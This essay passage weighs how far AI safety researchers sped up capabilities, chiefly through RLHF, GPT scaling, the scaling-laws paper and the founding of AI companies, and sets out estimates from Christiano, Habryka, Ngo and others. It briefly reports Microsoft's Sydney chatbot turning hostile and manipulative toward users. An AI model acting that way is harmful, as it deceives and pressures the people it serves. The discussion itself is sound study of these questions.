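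Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known by its internal codename, Sydney, seemed to test how much RLHF mattered. Soon after its launch in February 2023, users found that it could become hostile and manipulative. Habryka concluded that Microsoft had used the next best technique after RLHF and ended up with an economically unviable product. *What just happened?* also says that Sydney had no RLHF, and that its behaviour suggests RLHF was important in making ChatGPT pleasant to use.

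But the claim that Sydney lacked RLHF began as a guess by Gwern. He reasoned that Microsoft had been too rushed to set up such a complicated procedure, and that Sydney behaved like a model trained only to imitate. Microsoft's own description of the training mentioned fine-tuning but not RLHF. A later New Yorker article based on Microsoft sources, however, said the company had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, the model behind Sydney. Gwern suspected that Microsoft did so only after the embarrassing launch.

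Even if he was right, Sydney may have been a poor example of supervised fine-tuning. One participant in the discussion pointed out that it often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, neither of which was trained with RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft did the fine-tuning badly. Sydney could also search the web, so users could publish text about it for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

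Sydney shows that a rushed chatbot can go badly wrong, but it is only weak evidence about how a careful company would have managed without RLHF.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that you needed RLHF "to build a real chatbot". Ngo quotes him in a history of DeepMind that draws on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis was talking about Sparrow, a chatbot that the company trained with RLHF. He had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but after it worked he said that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to. His opinion is useful evidence because he had been sceptical and knew what his company had tried. But he was comparing RLHF with raw networks, which Christiano would agree make poor chatbots. His remark doesn't show how good Sparrow would have been with careful supervised fine-tuning instead.

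### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

PPO is awkward to run, because the developer needs a reward model and another network that predicts future reward, as well as the language model and a copy of its starting version. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the fact that ideal RLHF would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). If so, anyone who knows the old and new probabilities can work backwards to the reward:

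r = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out in a comparison of two answers. Putting this formula into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself. The developer can then train the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model or PPO, almost as easily as in supervised fine-tuning.

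Meta used PPO for its Llama 2 chatbot in 2023. For Llama 3 in 2024, it combined supervised fine-tuning, imitation of the model's own best answers, and DPO. A leading company could therefore make a competitive assistant without the reinforcement learning in RLHF. This supports Christiano's view that other techniques can do much the same job, but DPO itself grew out of RLHF research. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective that RLHF researchers had already set out, and might not have looked for it otherwise. The loss for comparing answers predates both methods. It comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

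Developers have also replaced many of the human raters with AI. Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper from late 2022 used a language model to judge which answers were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful. According to *What just happened?*, the company has since handed more and more of the process to AI systems. Christiano says he and others discussed this possibility early on, since a good enough model could predict people's preferences without new ratings.

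The biggest change has been the growth of reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained this way directly from a base model, without human ratings or supervised fine-tuning. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, a far larger gain in ability than RLHF had ever produced.

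R1-Zero's answers were unpleasant to read, however, and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning and a final stage that included a reward model trained on preferences. Developers in 2025 and 2026 have generally combined methods in this way. They use checkable answers to improve mathematics, programming and work as an agent, and preferences from people or AI systems where no computer can check the result. Preference training accounts for less of the recent improvement in what models can do.

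That makes RLHF's dependence share for these years smaller than its presence in almost every chatbot suggests. If supervised fine-tuning and selecting the best answers would have produced an adequate assistant, training on checkable answers could have started from that assistant. The share was probably highest in 2022 and 2023, when making models helpful accounted for more of the progress and DPO was not yet widely used.

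RLHF may still have contributed to the newer method indirectly. OpenAI's safety researchers had to build a lot of infrastructure to apply reinforcement learning to large language models, and their work showed that doing so was practical. DeepSeek's algorithm also kept RLHF's penalty for moving too far from a reference model. But reinforcement learning was developed elsewhere, and DeepMind had used it for years on games, where a computer can easily check who won. Someone who wanted to train a language model to solve mathematics problems could have started from that work.

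Human judgement could also become more important to capability again. Ngo thinks the next big bottleneck may be tasks that nobody can currently verify, and that safety researchers' work on supervising AI systems could supply training data for such tasks. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, but it can't easily tell whether a business plan is sound. If companies make progress on these tasks by training models on human judgements made with AI help, they will be using a direct descendant of RLHF.

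## Who else would have developed it, and how much time was saved

Even if RLHF made chatbots much better, safety researchers saved little time by developing it if somebody else was about to. They did most of the work of bringing learning from human feedback to large language models, though they didn't invent it. People disagree about how long others would have taken to do the same work.

### Learning from human feedback before 2017

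In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas published TAMER, in which a person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the moves it predicts the person will approve of. From 2011 Riad Akrour and colleagues in France instead asked people to compare two attempts at a task, and in 2012 Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for learning from such preferences. These researchers mostly wanted to train programs on tasks where a numerical reward is hard to write down, and weren't concerned with catastrophic risk from AI.

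Christiano first wrote about RLHF in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using a program in place of human judges. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

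The result was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It followed the same basic approach as Akrour's work, but Akrour had used small problems and hand-chosen features of behaviour. The new method used neural networks and worked on Atari games and complicated simulated robots. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. The paper estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

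So the basic idea was several years old, and the paper's main contribution was to show that it worked with deep learning and needed little human feedback. Three months later, Stone and three colleagues published Deep TAMER, which learned Atari bowling from 15 minutes of human feedback. For computer games, then, others may have been only a few months behind.

### From games to language models

Christiano wanted a version of the method for language models by the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype, but the language models of the time were too weak for it to look promising. For the next year or so, having the method early was therefore of little use to anyone who wanted a chatbot.

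Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with RLHF and go on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. The team used 5,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue a text in a particular style, and 60,000 to train it to summarise. It also had to build much of the software it needed, because colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

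Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. In its 2020 paper on summarising Reddit posts, the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that produced InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022. By then Christiano had left to work on theory, and Jan Leike had come from DeepMind to run the team.

ChatGPT came from a different group, led by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he worked mainly on reinforcement learning and had led PPO's development, the algorithm InstructGPT used. According to *What just happened?*, in 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several safety-minded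 researchers joined. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good reason.

ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas from InstructGPT. One researcher on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". People with some interest in safety therefore took part at every stage from 2017 to 2022. But the later the stage, the harder it is to call their contribution a side effect of safety research. Christiano and Irving were trying to prepare for more ambitious alignment methods, while the people who launched ChatGPT were releasing a product.

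### Christiano's case that others would have done it

In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said he had never thought that RLHF wouldn't happen. His team did it before it mattered much commercially, and he said somebody else would have done it once it did. Companies would have had more reason to make language models follow instructions as the models improved. If companies had never adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it.

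He was particularly confident about Schulman. He thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success whether or not RLHF existed, and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

Some rough dates make this plausible. Irving's team started in 2018, and OpenAI released InstructGPT about four years later. If Schulman had started from scratch in mid-2020, and better models and more commercial interest had halved the time he needed, he would have finished in mid-2022, about six months after InstructGPT and still before ChatGPT. If he had needed the full four years, he would have finished in 2024.

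Habryka wasn't impressed by this example, because Schulman was motivated by safety. Habryka's best guess was that Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Later events partly support both of them. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate more on alignment. But he had already helped launch the most successful AI product in the world, so his interest in safety can't have made him very reluctant to commercialise AI.

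Habryka also remembered earlier conversations differently. He said people had defended their work on RLHF by arguing that it might well not happen without them. He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, Christiano arguing that RLHF was unlikely to be an important commercial bottleneck because more capabilities researchers would be working on it if it were. If Christiano did argue this, ChatGPT is evidence against the argument, unless he is right that supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well. The argument depends on a field quickly noticing what is valuable, but by Christiano's own account the field had dismissed human feedback as impractical only a few years earlier.

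### Whether any team was independent

Habryka's main evidence was that no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He said that RLHF teams with no close connection to Christiano's would have changed his view more.

He got the dates wrong. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two and a half years later. Twenty months passed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Other companies couldn't have started developing RLHF for a model like GPT-3 in May 2020, because they didn't have one, so the longer gap helps his case less than it seems to. DeepMind trained its first comparable model, Gopher, at the end of 2020, and Google announced LaMDA in May 2021. That gave them between eighteen months and two years before ChatGPT came out.

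He was right about Anthropic. Amodei and Tom Brown, two of its founders, co-wrote the 2017 paper and OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, published in 2019.

DeepMind's case is less clear. Three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there: Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out DeepMind's own plan for learning what users want from their feedback and then training AI systems to do it. In 2019 Leike, Martic and Ngo worked on training characters in virtual worlds to follow written instructions. This was all before Irving brought OpenAI's experience with language models to DeepMind. He then started Gopher with Jack Rae and led the development of Sparrow, which DeepMind published in September 2022.

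Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI developed RLHF together, so DeepMind's work was neither a copy of OpenAI's nor independent of it. The DeepMind researchers could have replaced Christiano if he had done something else. But they were also working on safety, so we can't infer from their work what would have happened if the whole safety community had stayed away from RLHF.

Several other groups had no staff in common with these teams:

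| Group | What it did | How close it came to RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2016 | Used reinforcement learning to improve a question-answering program from people's feedback in conversation | Before the 2017 paper, but with small models |
| Heidelberg University, 2018 | Learned a reward from human ratings of 800 translations and used it to train a translation system | The same main steps, for one task |
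| MIT, 2019 | Trained a chatbot on signs of approval in users' replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model | Very close; OpenAI's 2020 paper cites it for the penalty |
| Technical University of Darmstadt, 2019 | Learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser | The same main steps, published two weeks before OpenAI's first results with language models |
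| Google, 2021–2022 | Trained LaMDA to predict human ratings, then used the predictions to choose its answers and some of its training data | A large general chatbot, but without reinforcement learning |

Anyone could read OpenAI and DeepMind's paper after June 2017, so it is hard to show that later work was independent of it. Academic researchers kept developing preference learning for robots and games, but much of that work built on the 2017 method. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites it alongside several later preference-learning methods. However, the Heidelberg group had been training language systems on simple feedback since 2016, so it was probably heading in this direction anyway.

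The table suggests that the idea of applying RLHF to language had almost no rediscovery lag. By September 2019, people outside the safety community had learned a reward from human judgements and used it to train a language system. But there is no clear case before ChatGPT of an unconnected team doing this with a general assistant as large as GPT-3. Doing so required a very large model, a budget for human raters and a belief that the result would be worth having. The lag that matters is how long it would have taken another company to have all three.

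Google had the model and the raters by 2021, and the way it used them may have been nearly as good as RLHF. LaMDA's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, then left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT. A commenter on Christiano's essay noted that people seemed impressed with the chatbots, and thought most of their personality came from prompts and fine-tuning on role-play. Outsiders didn't know whether the company had also used RLHF. Still, its founders, who hadn't worked at OpenAI, had made an appealing chatbot before ChatGPT showed how large the market was.

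### How much time Christiano and Habryka thought it saved

All the published estimates are guesses, and they don't all measure the same thing. Long after publishing *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano added a footnote saying that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He would "wildly guess" that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during this period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

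These numbers are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They also match the earlier example of someone as productive as sixty average researchers. But the estimate covers only one person's work, on early language models as well as RLHF. The combined effect of everyone who worked on RLHF was presumably larger.

The estimates for ChatGPT came from a dispute over Habryka's figure of $10 billion. Habryka thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added even $10 billion to the valuation, let alone to investment, because Codex, DALL-E and other products, along with the coming GPT-4, also accounted for much of the company's value. Habryka replied that he expected most of the money to come from Google's own budget and the rest of the industry. When analysts estimated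 that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Another participant thought Habryka's total of $200–500 billion for AI investment in 2023 was inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and spent $2 on equipment for every $1 on salaries, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI. That seemed too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The participant suggested a total of about $50 billion for the major companies. The $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, which would mean either that ChatGPT was much more important or that the $10 billion figure was much harder to believe.

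Christiano guessed that the 2–5% rise in investment he was willing to accept would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. For the one-year rise, the earlier formula with an exponent of 0.5 gives a roughly similar four to nine days, if investment has the same diminishing returns as researchers. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks in total.

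Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI, making it three to five times as effective at speeding up AGI as other money in AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so most of their disagreement about ChatGPT was about where the money would go.

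They also differed over how long the effect would last. Christiano thought that if ChatGPT hadn't shown people how good language models had become, GPT-4 probably would have. OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only brought the public's reaction forward by those fifteen weeks, then 7–27% of progress in that time must have depended on the reaction for the launch to save one to four weeks. Saving eight weeks would require more than half of all progress to depend on it, and saving sixteen would be impossible. Habryka's estimate therefore makes sense only if the launch had lasting effects that a later launch wouldn't have had.

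### What the estimates imply about RLHF

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which gives RLHF at least four to eight weeks. Christiano, who thought supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well, would attribute much less to it. Dividing the time saved by a dependence share shows how long the rediscovery lag would have to be:

| Estimate | Time saved | Lag if the share is 2% | Lag if the share is 10% |
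|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | About 4 days | About half a year | 6 weeks |
| Half of Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT | ½–2 weeks | 6 months to 2 years | 5–20 weeks |
| Half of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT | 4–8 weeks | 4–8 years | 9–18 months |

The 2% and 10% shares are illustrations that neither of them proposed, but they show what someone has to believe to defend each estimate. With a 2% share, Habryka's estimate requires a lag of four to eight years, which is very hard to believe given what researchers in Darmstadt and at Google had already done. With a 10% share, it requires nine to eighteen months, which is quite plausible and about as long as other companies had gone without developing RLHF for their own large models.

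Most of the disagreement is about the share of progress that depended on RLHF. The estimates of four days and six weeks differ by a factor of about ten. A factor of two comes from the lag, which is half a year for Christiano and about a year for Habryka, and the remaining factor of five comes from the difference between a 2% share and a 10% share. Finding another independent team would reduce the estimated lag, but it wouldn't settle how much progress depended on RLHF.

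A 10% share is too high if it counts only the improvement in chatbots' answers, because supervised fine-tuning would have produced much of that improvement. It is more believable if a chatbot without RLHF would have flopped and the investment that followed ChatGPT would have come much later. The share should be much smaller if Character.AI, or a version of ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, would soon have attracted the same attention.

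The lag also depends on whose work is removed. If Christiano alone had done something else, Irving, Amodei and Leike would still have wanted to train AI on human feedback, and the lag might have been about three months. If everyone motivated by safety had avoided the subject, eighteen months seems a reasonable guess. With a 2% share, the time saved is about two days for the three-month lag and eleven days for the eighteen-month lag. With a 10% share, it is nine days and about eight weeks. A safety researcher deciding in 2018 whether to join an existing RLHF project could therefore expect to have a small effect, even if the safety community as a whole had a large one.

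By the rough rule in the first section, 600 safety researchers would lose about six and a half years of work in total from a four-day speed-up, and 46 to 92 years from a speed-up of four to eight weeks. Christiano thinks the real loss from a small speed-up was smaller, because people were doing so little work on reducing risk each week in 2018. He is right if safety research grows in response to visible progress in AI, since an earlier ChatGPT would then also have brought more people into safety earlier. If the field would have grown at the same pace regardless, the lost weeks come at the end, when many more people are working on the problem.

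### Ngo's criticism and Marks's defence

In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls Christiano's arguments about RLHF "very suspect". He finds very little in OpenAI's papers that a far-sighted person who only wanted to advance capabilities would have done differently. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, but Ngo says the next step more or less never came. He gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective, but thinks it reads as a defence of Christiano's past decisions. He points out that the original version of the retrospective, from January 2023, didn't mention ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was already the most famous use of RLHF.

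When commenters pressed him, Ngo said he wasn't confident about what would have happened without RLHF. He mainly claimed that such questions are extremely hard to answer when people have reasons to prefer one answer. This is a good reason to put less weight on Christiano's estimate of a few days, since he was estimating the harm he did himself, but it doesn't show that the true number is higher. Ngo also accepted that correcting the InstructGPT result for overfitting might bring its hundredfold difference in model size "a long way down".

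Sam Marks, whose team at Anthropic continues this line of work, defended the decision to develop RLHF first, arguing that researchers need to understand a simple method before they can judge a complicated one. If debate seemed to work, for example, they would have to check that the benefit came from the debate and not just from the human ratings it used. Marks said that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, and that most of Christiano's arguments looked solid in retrospect. He wanted to see a careful estimate of alignment research's benefits before concluding that it had done more harm than good.

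Another commenter mentioned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of alignment research at AI companies, had praised OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper. He liked that the researchers had expected the method to break down if they trained too hard against the reward model, and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence. He said it might move him a bit from thinking that RLHF had gone badly in a predictable way towards thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time".

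Marks's argument is convincing about the order in which to study the methods, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to start in 2017. The best reason to doubt that comes from Christiano himself, who had expected debate and similar methods to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF therefore didn't work well even with GPT-3. Safety researchers could have studied other things until larger models arrived, and by then somebody else might have developed RLHF.

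## Effects through companies, scaling and investment

The estimates for RLHF cover only part of what safety-minded people did at AI companies. These people also decided how large to make the next model, carried knowledge from one company to another, founded companies and raised money for them. None of this requires a new idea, so a count of research ideas leaves it out. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano considered safety-minded people's role in training language models a stronger argument for harm than RLHF, though he doesn't seem to have been persuaded by it.

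### Scaling up GPT

Safety researchers didn't invent GPT. One commenter on Christiano's essay believed that OpenAI had developed it as an alignment strategy. Christiano replied that language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford's idea of pretraining one on a lot of text had nothing to do with alignment. The commenter agreed after looking into it. Google released BERT, another pretrained transformer, four months after GPT-1, so the field would have had the basic idea almost as soon without OpenAI.

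Some safety-minded people pushed to make the model much larger. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei began pushing for scale with GPT-2, hoping it would help safety research. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that he told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Irving remembers deciding to "just make the language models stronger" because his team had struggled to get models to obey instructions.

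The safety researchers at OpenAI didn't all agree about scaling. Mallaby's book names Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, which it calls the "starting gun" of a race. But Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

The sizes of other companies' models give some idea of how long the field would have taken to reach GPT-3 without Amodei and his colleagues:

| Model | Company | Date | Parameters |
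|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.12 billion |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.34 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

The largest models from companies other than OpenAI grew fiftyfold in the 16 months between BERT and Turing-NLG. At that pace, another company would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of 2020. But growth slowed after Megatron-LM to a doubling every six months, and at that rate, reaching GPT-3's size would have taken until October 2021. The other companies were therefore perhaps 6 to 17 months behind. If a tenth of the field's progress over that time depended on having GPT-3, scaling it up early put the field ahead by between two and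 a half and seven weeks.

This may be too low, because the other companies were partly reacting to GPT-2, whose design Nvidia copied. On the other hand, Ilya Sutskever had also believed in large networks for years, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. If Amodei alone had done something else, OpenAI might have trained a similar model a few months later. Even so, a few months at a 10% share is more than a week, which is longer than Christiano's guess of a few days for all his own work at OpenAI. The evidence fits his view that training language models mattered more than RLHF.

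### The scaling-laws paper

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws. They measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. When data and computing power weren't holding the model back, they found that

loss ∝ N^−0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84, a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. There were similar laws for the amount of data and computation. A company could therefore train some small models, extend the trend, and estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying for it.

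Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He originally also criticized Amodei over its release, citing him as someone who wouldn't hold back even work that directly accelerated the field. He retracted this criticism after one commenter said that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo had only inferred that Amodei was willing to publish, because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author.

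If 2% of other companies' progress during those six months would have depended on the paper, withholding it delayed them by three or four days. OpenAI could still use the results.

It is harder to say how much "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" accelerated the field after publication. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found the same kind of law in 2017, for language as well as for images and speech, but it got little attention. OpenAI's paper had more influence partly because GPT-3 followed four months later and seemed to confirm it. The paper also recommended that a company with ten times as much computing power make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, which meant that companies had spent two years training models that were too large on too little text. So the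 paper probably made companies more willing to spend money on scale, but it also led them to waste some of it.

### Irving's move to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind before GPT-3 was public. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thought language was of limited use to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving argued that people have such experience and that their writing contains what they have learned from it. He reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", to make this argument to his new colleagues.

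Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival at DeepMind "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he could tell DeepMind that it needed to do better. He and Jack Rae then started Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

Without Irving, DeepMind would have read about GPT-3 in May 2020 like everyone else, so his knowledge of OpenAI's models gave it a head start of months at most. His persuasiveness may have saved more time, but GPT-3's results were persuasive too. DeepMind also had other people who could have acted on those results. Rae and colleagues published a language model for very long texts in November 2019, so Ngo can't be quite right in recalling that the only people working on language there in 2018 and 2019 did so in game-like environments. It seems reasonable to guess that DeepMind would have started six months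 to a year later without Irving.

A late start at one company might not have delayed the whole field, especially since DeepMind's parent company, Google, was building large language models separately. But the team behind Gopher later discovered the mistake in OpenAI's scaling laws. Its next model, Chinchilla, was a quarter of Gopher's size and took the same computing power to train, but it performed better because it was trained on more than four times as much text. If Irving's move brought that discovery forward by several months, that may have been the move's largest effect on capabilities.

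The move also benefited safety. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that researchers asked about existential risk were expected to call it unhelpful alarmism from science fiction. Relaxing this rule took months of internal lobbying, and the arrival of people like Irving helped.

### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

Concern about AI risk contributed to the founding of all three companies. Shane Legg had given talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried about Google's control of DeepMind. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind to find funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to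 the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have had a motive to say this about one of his fiercest critics, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

Funders who cared about AI risk also provided much of the early money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation connected with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI has said it received about $130 million in donations in total. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime supporter of safety research, led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who supported effective altruism, led the next, of $580 million. Having built GPT-3, Anthropic's founders could probably have raised money elsewhere, since the AI company Inflection raised $225 million in 2022. But they might have started with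 less, or had to promise investors a product sooner.

Some of this money now goes into hardware. Situational Awareness, an investment fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly on OpenAI's alignment staff, has put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production, according to Ngo. One commenter didn't regard the fund as part of the safety community, but another pointed out that its research director, Carl Shulman, used to work at MIRI. The sum is small compared with what the industry spends, but removing a bottleneck can make the rest of that spending more productive. The time saved depends on how soon another investor would have noticed the same opportunity.

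### Counting companies as capability contributions

Critics of the small-share argument say that helping to create an AI company should count as capabilities work. OpenAI and Anthropic have produced a large part of the past decade's progress, so on this view the safety community has a large share even if it has few researchers.

Suppose the two companies produced 40% of the progress, and that safety-minded founders, funders and staff deserve half the credit for the companies' existence. The community's share is then 20%, far above the 1% or so that a count of researchers suggests. But without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, and most of the others would have found work in AI. If they would have achieved 80% as much elsewhere, the companies' existence added only a fifth of that 20%, or 4%. Over ten years, that is nearly five months of progress.

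These percentages are guesses, but they help in judging larger estimates. A commenter on *What just happened?*, who thought Ngo exaggerated the community's influence, put the total acceleration at 24 to 48 months at most. In this example, 24 months in a decade is the full 20%, which assumes that nobody else would have made up for any of the lost work. For 48 months, the safety community would also need all the credit for both companies. Five months is still much more than anyone has estimated for RLHF.

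The calculation leaves out the effect on competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put much more effort into chatbots. Some of Google's progress since then therefore also depended on OpenAI. But Google's earlier work made OpenAI's work possible, so the same reasoning would give Google's researchers part of the credit for ChatGPT.

### When "someone else" is also a safety researcher

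Safety-minded people had often helped to build the rival companies too, which weakens any argument the founders could make that another company would have built the same systems anyway. Ngo raises this objection to the same excuse for launching ChatGPT. In 2022, safety researchers were deeply involved in developing ChatGPT at OpenAI, Sparrow at DeepMind and the first version of Claude at Anthropic.

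Existing AI companies also gave founders a reason to start new ones. Musk and Altman could cite DeepMind as a reason to start OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders could cite OpenAI. Ngo says that Amodei, by racing on OpenAI's behalf, did much to create the problem that Amodei now says Anthropic is racing to solve.

If the three chatbots had been on track to reach the public three months apart, stopping any one team would have delayed the first chatbot by at most three months. Stopping all three teams would have delayed it until a company with no such connection was ready. That might not have taken long, because Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public before ChatGPT came out. But a general assistant as capable as ChatGPT could have taken much longer.

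*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that other companies were close enough to limit what restraint could achieve. It uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released nearly 14 months later, at 150, so one point represents about three weeks of progress. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 equalled OpenAI's o3 and was one point behind o3-pro.

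This is good evidence that by 2024 the three safety-linked companies would soon have lost their lead if they had paused. It is weaker evidence about 2019. By 2024, Meta and xAI knew that large language models worked and that people would pay for them, and they could hire people who had already trained one. Following a few weeks behind a leader is much easier than choosing the same direction with nobody to follow.

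### Whether better hardware made it inevitable

Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable", and that enormous models and the race to build them could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo, who also criticises the company, thinks she is wrong because she underestimates Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. As computation gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to train a model of a given size, and eventually one of them will.

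Suppose nobody else had been willing to spend more than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. Epoch AI has estimated that the price of computation halves roughly every two and a half years, so it might have taken about eight years for hardware improvements alone to bring a model like GPT-3 within that budget. Epoch AI has also estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling about every eight months. With both trends, a project with a tenth of the budget could have matched GPT-3 in less than two years. But some of those algorithms came from people who were working on large language models because of GPT-3.

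Given Ngo's reply, somebody would very likely have built large language models anyway, though possibly years later. The best reason to expect a shorter delay is that Microsoft, Nvidia and Google were already increasing their spending.

### Whether the alternatives would have been worse

Some people at DeepMind defended work on language models as a safer way to reach AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Sam Marks of Anthropic still thinks language models are safer than what might otherwise have been built. He says today's AI could have been more prone to causing havoc, could have reasoned without writing its thoughts out in words that people can monitor, or could have been good at making money but nearly useless for investigating another AI's behaviour.

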